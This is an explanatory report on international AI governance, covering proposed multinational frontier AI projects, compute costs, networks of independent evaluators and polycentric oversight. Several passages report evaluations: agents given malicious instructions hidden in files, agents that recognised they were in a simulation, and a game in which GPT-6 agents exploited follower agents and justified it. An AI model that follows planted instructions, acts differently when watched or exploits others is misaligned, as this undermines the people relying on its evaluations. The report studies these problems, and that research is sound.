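| Strategy | Close to the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | No, the supplier can refuse service | Cheap at first, with a continuing cost of dependency |
| Adopt open-weight models | More than six months behind, and the gap could grow | Partly | Yes |
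| Back national champions | Behind, because efforts are fragmented | Partly, though foreigners may own much of the company | No, each country duplicates the same infrastructure |
| Join a multinational partnership | Yes, with pooled resources and well-chosen research | Yes, through shared governance and guaranteed access | Yes, members share the cost |

The partnership comes out best in every column of the table, but it is the only one of the four strategies that does not exist yet. The table therefore compares its intended results with the known faults of the other three.

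Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to dismiss. They cost little, and Abecassis and colleagues accept that some are only about three months behind the best closed models in certain capabilities. But they argue that licences can forbid military or commercial uses, and that a follower pays repeatedly to catch up while the leaders collect the profits. They also expect security agencies to stop the release of open-weight models once these become dangerous enough, which would widen the gap. This last point matters most, but it is a forecast about both the American and Chinese governments. If only the United States restricted its companies' models, bridge powers could still use Chinese ones.

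### What the partners would pool

The economic case for pooling is that training a model is a fixed cost. A $6 billion training run costs the same whether five million or 500 million people use the result. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. The partners could share the training cost and afford a model that none of them could afford alone.

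The partner states would also pool researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who might not move, such as a French scientist who has spent 15 years in California. The memo expresses the hope that good salaries, frontier-scale computing and a public mission would bring many such researchers home.

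Most training data is already public. The main expense is paying experts to label and correct it, and members could share that cost and add their own datasets.

The project would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, because a research team needs a critical mass. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff. Their governments would oversee appointed leaders, who would run the project without waiting for consensus on each decision. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The project would seek an advantage through new methods and through reliability, which banks and hospitals need before they can use AI widely, rather than try to match American spending. Even if it fell short, it would leave behind trained people, data and infrastructure. Abecassis and colleagues concede that only a model competitive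 with the most advanced ones would free members from the choice between dependency and weakness.

### Intelsat, a company owned by states

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought think any feasible international project must also appeal to the United States. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States agreed to share satellite technology it could have developed alone. Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned and ran the world's communications satellites. The United States wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a system imposed on them would have undermined that aim. Member states invested in Intelsat, paid to use it, received a return and had free access to its inventions. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites.

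Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision required 12.5% on top of the American votes, so some Europeans had to agree. For certain decisions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In exchange for favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40%.

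MacAskill adapted this design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Other countries and large companies could buy in later. He would invite China to do so, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

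The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would promise not to train a model with more than 10^27 operations outside the project without its permission. Non-members that respected this limit would receive cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade with members. Like MAGIC, the project would have a monopoly on the most advanced AI, but MacAskill says far more about who would control it.

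American leadership would have physical limits as well as legal ones. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. In a footnote to Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse the kill switches. He suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

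### One vote on a release

The United States alone has the simple majority needed for the project's ordinary decisions. Releasing a new model is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be for countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares but could not vote.

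If all the equity counts towards the total, the United States and the other founders have 67%, just above the 66.7% they need. With equal stakes, each of the eight smaller founders would hold about 1.9%. If one of them refused, the founders' share in favour would fall to 65.1%, and the release would be blocked unless enough later members voted for it. If only five of the smaller founders voted with the United States, together they would have 61.4% and would need another 5.3 points from later members.

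The result changes greatly if non-voting shares do not count. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or 67.5%. The United States could then pass the two-thirds test alone, and only the rule about founders would restrain it. But the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's proposal omits that rule, so under its wording, selling shares to companies could give the United States control of every decision.

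A better draft would follow the original Intelsat rule, which was safer because it required a fixed number of allied votes in addition to the American ones, so the allied votes would still be needed if the total changed.

MacAskill accepts that the United States would dominate ordinary decisions because he thinks the most likely alternative is American control with no foreign votes. He expects the United States to value shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets. These threats look unlikely today, but would be more plausible if leaders believed that AGI was close. He has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote about it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

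### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies and spreading their ownership across the world. Individuals, pension funds and governments could all buy shares, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the company but promise not to seize it. To make seizure harder, the company could put some data centres abroad and let a large enough group of foreign governments disable those in the host country. Influential investors would also have a reason to oppose seizure, since they could lose money.

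This model needs no treaty and little public money, and Bostrom thinks the present arrangement already approximates it. He argues that it would be fairer than a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from zero to one. The coefficient is about 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, and would be 0.96 for a national project even if every American had an equal stake.

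A company can have many owners and still be controlled by a few of them. Bostrom's example company has shares with one, ten or 1,000 votes each. If it issued 999,000 shares with one vote and 1,000 shares with 1,000 votes, the holders of the second group would own 0.1% of the shares and cast just over half the votes. Bostrom hopes profits and votes will be widely spread. Anthropic's public offering spread the profits, but the founders kept a majority of the general vote. One reader of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would support the model only if early shareholders gave up much of their voting power, which they have little reason to do.

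Shares do not guarantee access to the models either. If another directive like June's cut off foreign users, a pension fund in Oslo could own part of the company while Norwegian hospitals lost its service. Bostrom acknowledges that a host government may restrict sales abroad. He argues only that being able to invest would give rival states less reason to race. For a bridge power, owning shares would offer some compensation for weakness through a share of the profits, but would do little to reduce dependency. As Bostrom points out, most of the company's taxes would also go to the host country, which is one reason other states might prefer an Intelsat.

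### A "CERN for AI" with several sites

European proposals usually take CERN as their model. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has called for a "CERN for AI", and *Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents a design for one. Its earlier report, *CERN for AI*, proposes a single hub for researchers and one to five separate computing hubs, at a cost of €30–35 billion over three years. The project would pursue several approaches to trustworthy AI at once, and private companies could build on its public research.

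Keeping the researchers together while spreading the computers across member countries is a sensible compromise. Sharing a building matters more for scientists than for chips, and no single host country could seize all the computing power. But each member may want a research centre too. Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* warns that the European Union's initiative, RAISE, could become "everything and nothing at once". The paper recommends one central hub for basic research, connected to a network of programmes with specific missions. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* also stresses that the real CERN is in one place, and that visiting scientists take what they learn back to their own countries.

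### The cost of reaching the frontier

Researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Abecassis and colleagues counted 1,079,000 in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined, or about 7% of the American total.

These figures add up to about 1.4 million chips, only a fraction of the world's total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global capacity at 17.1 million, and You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, estimated around 20 million by May. Both the six countries and the United States probably have several times as many chips as the memo counted for them. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of that power is in Europe and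 Japan, but governments there could not simply assign it to a joint project.

Even 79,000 chips could train a large model. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. Working on nothing else, the chips would complete 10^26 operations, Thomas's threshold for a frontier developer, in about 37 days. A run of 10^27 operations, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, would take them about a year.

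The memo also projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $480 million in 2025, if the cost grows 2.4 times each year. A leading computing cluster would cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion, with growth of 1.9 times each year. A group of rich countries could afford both. But the training figure excludes salaries, and each figure covers only one run or one cluster, while a laboratory needs many experiments and failed attempts for every successful model.

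Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the price of the memo's 2028 cluster in less than 12 days. This comparison overstates how much more they spend on training frontier models, because most of the computing power they buy serves customers.

Costs may also grow faster than projected. The memo notes that Dario Amodei expected training runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026. If he was right and costs continued to grow 2.4-fold a year, a leading run in 2028 would cost $29–58 billion.

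European plans are also running late. The memo projected five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, by 2027. According to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), the European Union will choose the winners around the start of 2027, and they will have up to 18 months after signing to begin operations, so some may not open until mid-2028 or later. The EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract €20 billion from investors. Together, that is about a twentieth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. Governments would buy time on the machines, so a joint project would have to share them with paying customers.

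Abecassis and colleagues reply that skill can substitute for money. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came close to the frontier while spending less. In a more recent example from Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. These examples support the idea that a partnership could build a good model cheaply, but they are weaker evidence that it could stay at the frontier, because richer laboratories can use the same methods on larger models.

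A broader coalition would have better odds. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 Europe will have about 5% of the world's computing power, China 15%, the United States 69% and all other countries 11%. If every country except China and the United States joined, the partnership would have 16%, nearly a quarter as much as the United States. That would require India, the Gulf states and others with very different interests to join.

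All these plans still depend on American hardware. According to a note in the memo, sufficient computing power means US-produced chips in practice, and reducing this dependency would require separate investment in semiconductors. Washington could therefore slow the project by restricting exports, although American chip designers need machines made by the Dutch company ASML. The partners could probably build a strong model with the money now under discussion, but could not count on keeping up with the leaders.

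### Who would join, and how quickly

Governments have so far shown more interest in setting common rules for AI than in building it together. At a G7 lunch in June, Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada agreed but the meeting produced nothing binding. In October, Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the European Union to draft a Middle Power Charter, and *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) proposes that it cover technological sovereignty. The Finland-Norway call also focused more on common rules than on building AI together.

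Chatham House finds that middle powers are not seeking alliances to pool their resources against the United States and China. The United Arab Emirates instead became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project. For a rich country on good terms with Washington, this may be quicker and cheaper than joining a partnership of middle powers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match the two leaders, but that together they can preserve some freedom of choice.

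In February, the European Union launched its own project, a competition to fund one team to train a frontier model, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge* (2026) gives the target size as more than 400 billion parameters. The project resembles the national-champion strategy on a continental scale. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) reports that in July more than 100 experts advised the Commission to work with trusted partners facing similar constraints, and warned that the next one or two years could be decisive.

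Negotiating a treaty could take most of that time. The United States signed the Intelsat agreement in August 1964, two years after it passed its satellite law, and that was fast for an international organisation. But Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year, or about elevenfold in two years. At that rate, the six G7 countries would need about 860,000 H100-equivalents by the end of a two-year negotiation to keep the share of world computing power that 79,000 gave them at the start.

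Forethought attributes the speed of the Intelsat negotiations to a small group of negotiators, an American desire for a quick victory in the space race, and interim terms that postponed the difficult questions. It also helped that the Europeans had no realistic alternative. America's allies have more leverage over AI because they provide essential parts of the chip supply chain, so they might hold out longer for better terms. Bostrom counts speed as an advantage of his own model, since a company can sell shares under existing law while diplomats are still negotiating.

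### Whether members would share their secrets

Frontier developers protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, and members would have to agree on who owns the knowledge they bring and the knowledge they create together. Abecassis and colleagues propose separate rules for each. They also mention a Franco-British collaboration on federated learning, in which computing centres train a shared model without handing over their data. This protects data such as hospital records, but not the finished model, which somebody must store and run.

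A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Bostrom raises a similar worry about a CERN for AI, where staff from many countries might work under diplomatic protection. Intelsat had trouble getting technical information from military satellites because of American export rules, and AGI would have far greater military value.

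Forethought proposes giving a few founders full technical access and everyone else much less. This is plausible for the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence, but harder for a partnership meant to include India, Brazil and the whole European Union. Splitting the encrypted weights among the founders would protect the model in storage. But to run it, the project must decrypt the weights on machines in some member's territory, where a determined government might be able to copy them.

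### One more competitor

One contributor to the discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that without a pause in AI development, a CERN for AI would become just another laboratory, two or three generations behind the leaders. It could also add a competitor to a race that is already dangerous. These objections cannot both apply in full, because a laboratory that far behind would put little pressure on anyone. The closer it came to catching up, the more reason the American and Chinese leaders would have to hurry.

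Abecassis and colleagues reply that a public project could work on reliability because it would not need to maximise profits or market share. They add that its reputation for responsible development might attract researchers and push other laboratories to improve. This reply addresses only the commercial motive for racing. Governments would fund the project because they feared falling behind, and Abecassis and colleagues themselves tell them in the memo that their window of opportunity is closing.

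MacAskill's version would reduce the number of racers by bringing American development into one project, although China might continue alone. He accepts that the project's larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but thinks this is worthwhile if the project gains enough of a lead to stop for a few months at the most dangerous stage. The benefit therefore depends on the members agreeing to stop. He also mentions that allies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", much like the Blueprint's partnership, if the United States refused to share control. They could threaten to cut corners with it or sell its weights to China. Carrying out these threats would cause much of the harm that his project is meant to prevent.

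### A federation or a new central controller

The Blueprint's partnership would be a federation if its members kept real authority. They would remain free to regulate AI, buy foreign models and fund national laboratories. But the memo leaves open whether the partnership would license its models to members, run them centrally or publish them. A member with its own copy of the weights could leave and keep using the model. If the partnership ran every copy, a member that fell out with the others could lose access, much as it could now with an American supplier. Abecassis and colleagues expect members' differing interests to make a complete cut-off unlikely. A licence that survived a member's departure would protect access more reliably, but it would make the model somewhat less secure.

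MacAskill's project would be a federation of its founders, but it would have central control over everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first AGI project could become a world government by default. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project could become too powerful for any outsider to resist. A coalition would be even harder to resist than a single country, because it would start with more military power and could control the entire chip supply chain. Forethought still prefers a coalition to a project run by one government, because the coalition's members could restrain one another.

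MacAskill's draft treaty would also make the founding terms temporary, requiring a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States kept a similar promise over Intelsat and accepted a smaller vote, but it had always expected its technological lead to shrink. With AGI, its lead might be growing when the deadline arrived, and its allies would then need some way to make it negotiate. The kill switches and divided weights could give the allies that leverage if Washington had accepted these controls at the start.

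## Networks of independent evaluators

A country that cannot afford to train a frontier model may still be able to hire people who can test one. Some writers therefore want to spread expertise and oversight across many institutions, even if development stays with a few companies. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) worries that governments depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. He supports the independent testing that Finland and Norway called for, but is wary of the new global institution they suggested.

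### How the Internet divides authority

No single organisation runs the Internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards that let networks work together. Each regional registry coordinates the numbers that identify networks and devices in its part of the world. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates critical identifiers such as domain names. When someone in Nairobi opens a website hosted in Oslo, the connection depends on all three, but none of them could run the whole system.

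Internet security developed in a similar way. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted large parts of the network, and the response was uncoordinated. The CERT Coordination Center opened soon afterwards but never became a global authority, and incident-response teams multiplied around particular networks, industries and countries. In 1990 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) gave them a way to exchange information across borders. Its members now include government, commercial and academic teams.

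Komaitis would copy this pattern for AI without recreating the organisations. Evaluators would follow common standards, so that others could compare a test in London with one in Nairobi or repeat a Singaporean benchmark elsewhere. Institutions accredited as having the skill and security to handle frontier systems would get controlled access to models, and would share incident reports and sensitive findings through trusted channels. Local evaluators could catch problems that distant ones miss, such as a failure in a language that nobody at the developer speaks.

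Parts of this plan already exist. In May, Singapore announced a programme to accredit outside AI testers, which the AI Verify Foundation (2026) describes as the first of its kind in Asia. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. That overlooks tests by government institutes, though these also need the companies' cooperation.

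### The network of AI institutes

An international network of government AI institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members dropped "safety" from the original name and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They do not always want the same things from the network. The American institute, CAISI, intends to use the discussions partly to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

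The network mainly produces shared evaluation methods. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the members' early agreement that evaluators should state what a test is for, report their uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The members had not agreed on how much to publish when the details might help someone misuse a model. In July they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance, which covers choosing benchmarks, bringing out a model's full ability and keeping results comparable.

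Other countries are still building institutes. On June 8, Germany formally decided to create one (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government has not yet decided what happens when the institute's researchers find a serious risk.

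### What the joint tests show

Members have published three joint tests, the latest from July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes that test, which examined AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cyberattacks.

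For the fraud and leakage tests, members translated 156 tasks from English into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read. Singapore ran two models on the tasks, and human annotators in the participating countries judged the results. The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%.

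The exercise was mainly a trial of methods, and it exposed several weaknesses. Each result came from a single run. In English, the agents appeared to recognise at least seven times that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour might have differed in real use. Two other AI models also judged every task, and they disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a later study by Singapore and South Korea of accidental data leaks in 12 routine office tasks.

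The members did not have equal control over the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes the authority to decide what to test from control of the computing power, money and model access needed to test it. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the July 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Since Canada is rich, national income alone cannot explain the division of work. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

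An evaluator that cannot rerun a test cannot check somebody else's conclusion, which matters for Komaitis's plan. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan experts best placed to notice the Kiswahili errors had little control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test but did not control the resources were never more than partly independent. They admit that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat a test.

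Independence can be inexpensive for a narrow task. Sunbird AI in Uganda, one of only two projects that the study rated highly independent, used about 20 grant-funded hours on advanced chips for one of its speech-recognition studies. In another project, researchers in Barcelona analysed African hospitals' ultrasound scans on a single consumer-grade chip. The hospitals could probably have obtained the hardware, but they lacked the expertise and authority to run the project. Testing a frontier model before its release also requires the developer's permission, regardless of funding.

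### Access without a legal right

AISI is among the network's strongest members and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But it has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Giving it that power would require legislation.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that officials wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes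 that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

AISI regained access after 17 days. Developers could again share models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But a company can release a model in less than 17 days. The episode also showed that the US government could cut off every foreign evaluator at once, since most leading developers are American, and adding more institutes would not change that.

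The European Union has stronger legal powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, whose AI Office belongs to the network, demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, though only within the European market.

### When several centres govern well

The theory behind such networks began with the study of local government. In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, examined American metropolitan areas where dozens of authorities overlapped. Reformers thought the overlap was wasteful and wanted to merge the authorities. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called the arrangement "polycentric", meaning that it had many formally independent centres of decision-making. They argued that such authorities could work as a system if they took account of one another, by competing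 or making contracts, and had a common way to settle conflicts.

Elinor Ostrom tested the idea on American police forces. Smaller departments generally served neighbourhoods better, while larger organisations ran crime laboratories more efficiently, so the right size depended on the task. For AI, this would favour using local testers to find failures in a particular language, and a shared facility for expensive work such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

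Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares communities that shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. In the arrangements that lasted, everyone knew who had a right to use the resource, and the users could help change rules that did not suit local conditions. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties grew with repeated or serious violations. Users could settle disputes at little expense, and higher authorities respected the community's right to organise. Larger systems had layers, with local bodies inside regional ones.

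The AI network has clear membership and is developing common methods, but it has no penalties for developers and no procedure for settling disputes. The White House's request also showed that the government with the most influence over developers does not always respect the other members' work. The communities Elinor Ostrom studied had another advantage, because the people who overused a fishery would suffer when the fish ran out. An AI developer collects the revenue from a release, while much of the danger falls on others.

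### The lever each actor holds alone

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies polycentric theory to the frontier AI companies and the actors around them. It argues that each actor has some leverage it can use without waiting for an agreement, although that leverage is limited.

| Actor | What it can do alone | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Publish who can halt a project, and how long each model took to build and to check | Rivals can continue at full speed |
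| Other developers, including those of open-weight models | Publish the same records for every release | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Governments and militaries | Refuse to fund or buy systems without clear answers about who controls them | Secrecy, and borders |
| Investors | Question companies, vote against managers or refuse money | They have already bet heavily on speed |
| Companies that deploy AI | Refuse to buy a system, or let a named person overrule it | The developer may find other customers |

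Independent evaluators do not appear in this list. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They contrast this with bank supervision, where a bank cannot stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but not the power to give orders.

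The paper therefore proposes a supervisory team inside each laboratory, paid from a common fund. The team could halt training runs above a set size, releases above a set level of capability, and the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. A contract could create these powers before any law did. They would take effect only once enough laboratories had joined, so that the first company to sign would not be penalised.

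A contract is least reliable when the stakes are high, because a company facing a costly halt could withdraw from it. The paper acknowledges this and says durable oversight will need a statute. It also lists 50 older ways to let someone say no, from football referees to quarantine, but offers them as illustrations rather than proof that the same methods would work for AI. Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have some interest in its conclusions.

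### Competing centres among AI agents

Polycentric systems often rely on exit. If people can leave a bad authority for a better one, leaders have a reason to behave well. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) tested this mechanism in a game played by AI agents.

Each simulation had 30 agents, all running on GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models. An agent could work alone and lose 1 per round, or join a group whose members split that loss equally. A follower lost another 0.6 per round by giving up control, so joining left it better off only in groups of at least three. The leader of a group could also exploit a follower, taking 0.4 from it each round. Followers could leave only at the end of a five-round period, and exploited followers had to leave then.

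A leader who exploited one follower for a full period would gain about 1.96, allowing for a 1% chance that the game would end after each round. The follower would then leave, which would raise everyone else's share of the cost. Over the rest of the game, the leader could expect to lose about 2.26 from this in a group of seven, which is more than the gain, but only 1.70 in a group of eight, which is less. The 30 agents would have to form between five and ten groups for all of them to belong to groups that were both worth joining and safe from exploitation.

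Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran five pairs of simulations for 20 periods each. In each pair, one simulation began with a single leader in charge of all 30 agents, and the other began with every agent alone. Competing groups emerged in all ten simulations. At least two groups of three to seven members existed in 117 of the 200 periods. But the groups were unstable, and some grew to as many as 14 members before followers left and new groups formed.

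Having several centres did not prevent abuse. After the first period, followers were exploited 52.9% of the time in simulations where agents began under a single leader, and 42.2% of the time in those where agents began alone. Followers who began under a single leader ended up worse off as a group than if they had worked alone. Those who began alone gained slightly, but leaders took 91.9% of the benefit of sharing costs.

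The calculation assumes that nobody replaces a follower who leaves, but leaders in the simulations could recruit others. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave a more capable model, GPT-6 Sol, 1,988 of the decisions about exploitation that Luna had faced. Sol chose to exploit another follower in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna. When only Sol did so, it mostly justified the choice by stressing that new or returning members would replace those who left.

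The experiment is too artificial to predict how governments or evaluators will behave. It used only five random starting points, exploitation always led to departure, and Sol never faced the consequences of its choices. Still, it is useful for showing that leaving punishes a leader only if the leader cannot easily replace whoever left. An evaluator's departure would have little effect on a developer that could invite a more agreeable evaluator.

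Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also warn that formally separate centres may behave alike if the same AI model controls them. Evaluators could have a similar problem, because several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's testing software. Sharing it makes their results easier to compare but could give them the same blind spots.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) takes the idea of AI systems holding authority further. It argues that some systems, whether or not they are conscious or have legal rights, already shape society enough to count as a fourth actor alongside people, states and businesses. It proposes a federal, polycentric system in which the four actors check one another.

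Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also criticise testing regimes, including Britain's, for assuming that evaluators can specify a system's risks in advance. The agents that recognised they were in a simulation give this criticism some support. But the criticism is a better reason to monitor systems after release than to abandon tests. The design also assumes liberal democracies with market economies, and the paper leaves other political systems, such as China's, for separate study.

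### Where the Internet comparison breaks down

Internet standards spread largely because adopters gained from them. A network that ignored the common protocols could not exchange data with the others, so it had a reason to comply even if nobody could punish it. Acting on a safety finding, by contrast, often puts a developer at a disadvantage. If an evaluator discovers that a model deceives its users, the developer may have to delay a profitable release while its competitors carry on.

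Incident-response teams also usually worked for the owners of the machines they protected. A university's team could examine the university's own computers after an attack, and the university wanted them repaired. An AI evaluator needs the owner's permission to examine a system, and the owner may not welcome the findings.

The comparison holds better for flaws that a developer can fix easily. When AISI finds a way round a model's safeguards, the company can close the gap before criminals discover it, which gives the company a good reason to share the model. Cooperation is more likely to fail when addressing the finding would mean delaying the model's release by months or not releasing it at all.

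Customers could bring the incentives closer together. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that hospitals and banks can use AI quickly only if they can defend the decisions it influences, so they should prefer developers that welcome outside checks. If insurers and government buyers also required an accredited evaluation, refusing one would cost a developer sales. But this pressure would have little effect on models that companies keep for their own use, and customers might not pay for protection against disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

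### When two evaluators disagree

Suppose two institutes test the same agent shortly before its release, which neither has the power to stop. Both could do competent work, yet one could report that the agent is unsafe and the other that it is acceptable. In the July 2025 exercise, some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some of the AI judges counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished.

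The institutes' results could also differ by chance. If an agent's true pass rate were 46%, and each institute drew its own sample of 156 tasks, their results would differ by more than 11 percentage points about one time in 20.

At present the developer would read both reports and decide for itself whether to release the agent. It could quote the favourable report without having to answer the other. The network has published no procedure for choosing between its members' conflicting findings. A government with legal powers could still restrict the agent in its own market, but the agent would remain available elsewhere.

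The institutes could resolve some disagreements themselves. They could exchange full records of what the agent did to see whether they had scored the same behaviour differently. A larger test would show whether the difference was due to chance. But some disagreements are about values. For example, the annotators in the joint exercise were unsure whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. More testing cannot settle how much privacy to give up for convenience, or how much risk of a catastrophe to accept.

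If even one accredited evaluator objected, a law or contract could require the developer to wait until it had answered the objection in writing. Sweden has a weaker arrangement for legislation, which Rosenbacke and colleagues cite as a precedent. Senior judges publish their opinion of a bill before parliament votes. They cannot block it, but a government that ignores them must do so openly. A similar rule for AI would leave the final decision with the developer, but the public would know that an evaluator had objected.

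## Community-run AI systems joined in a federation

An evaluator can warn the public about a company's model but cannot offer an alternative. Audrey Tang and Caroline Green want schools, clinics, unions and neighbourhoods to run their own AI systems, called Kamis, within limits that the users set. No Kami would be in charge of the others.

### Tang and Green's design

A Kami can be small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and Tang has used one on a flight with no internet connection. Tang says a Kami's memory and record of sources stay with the people it serves, who can replace its underlying language model.

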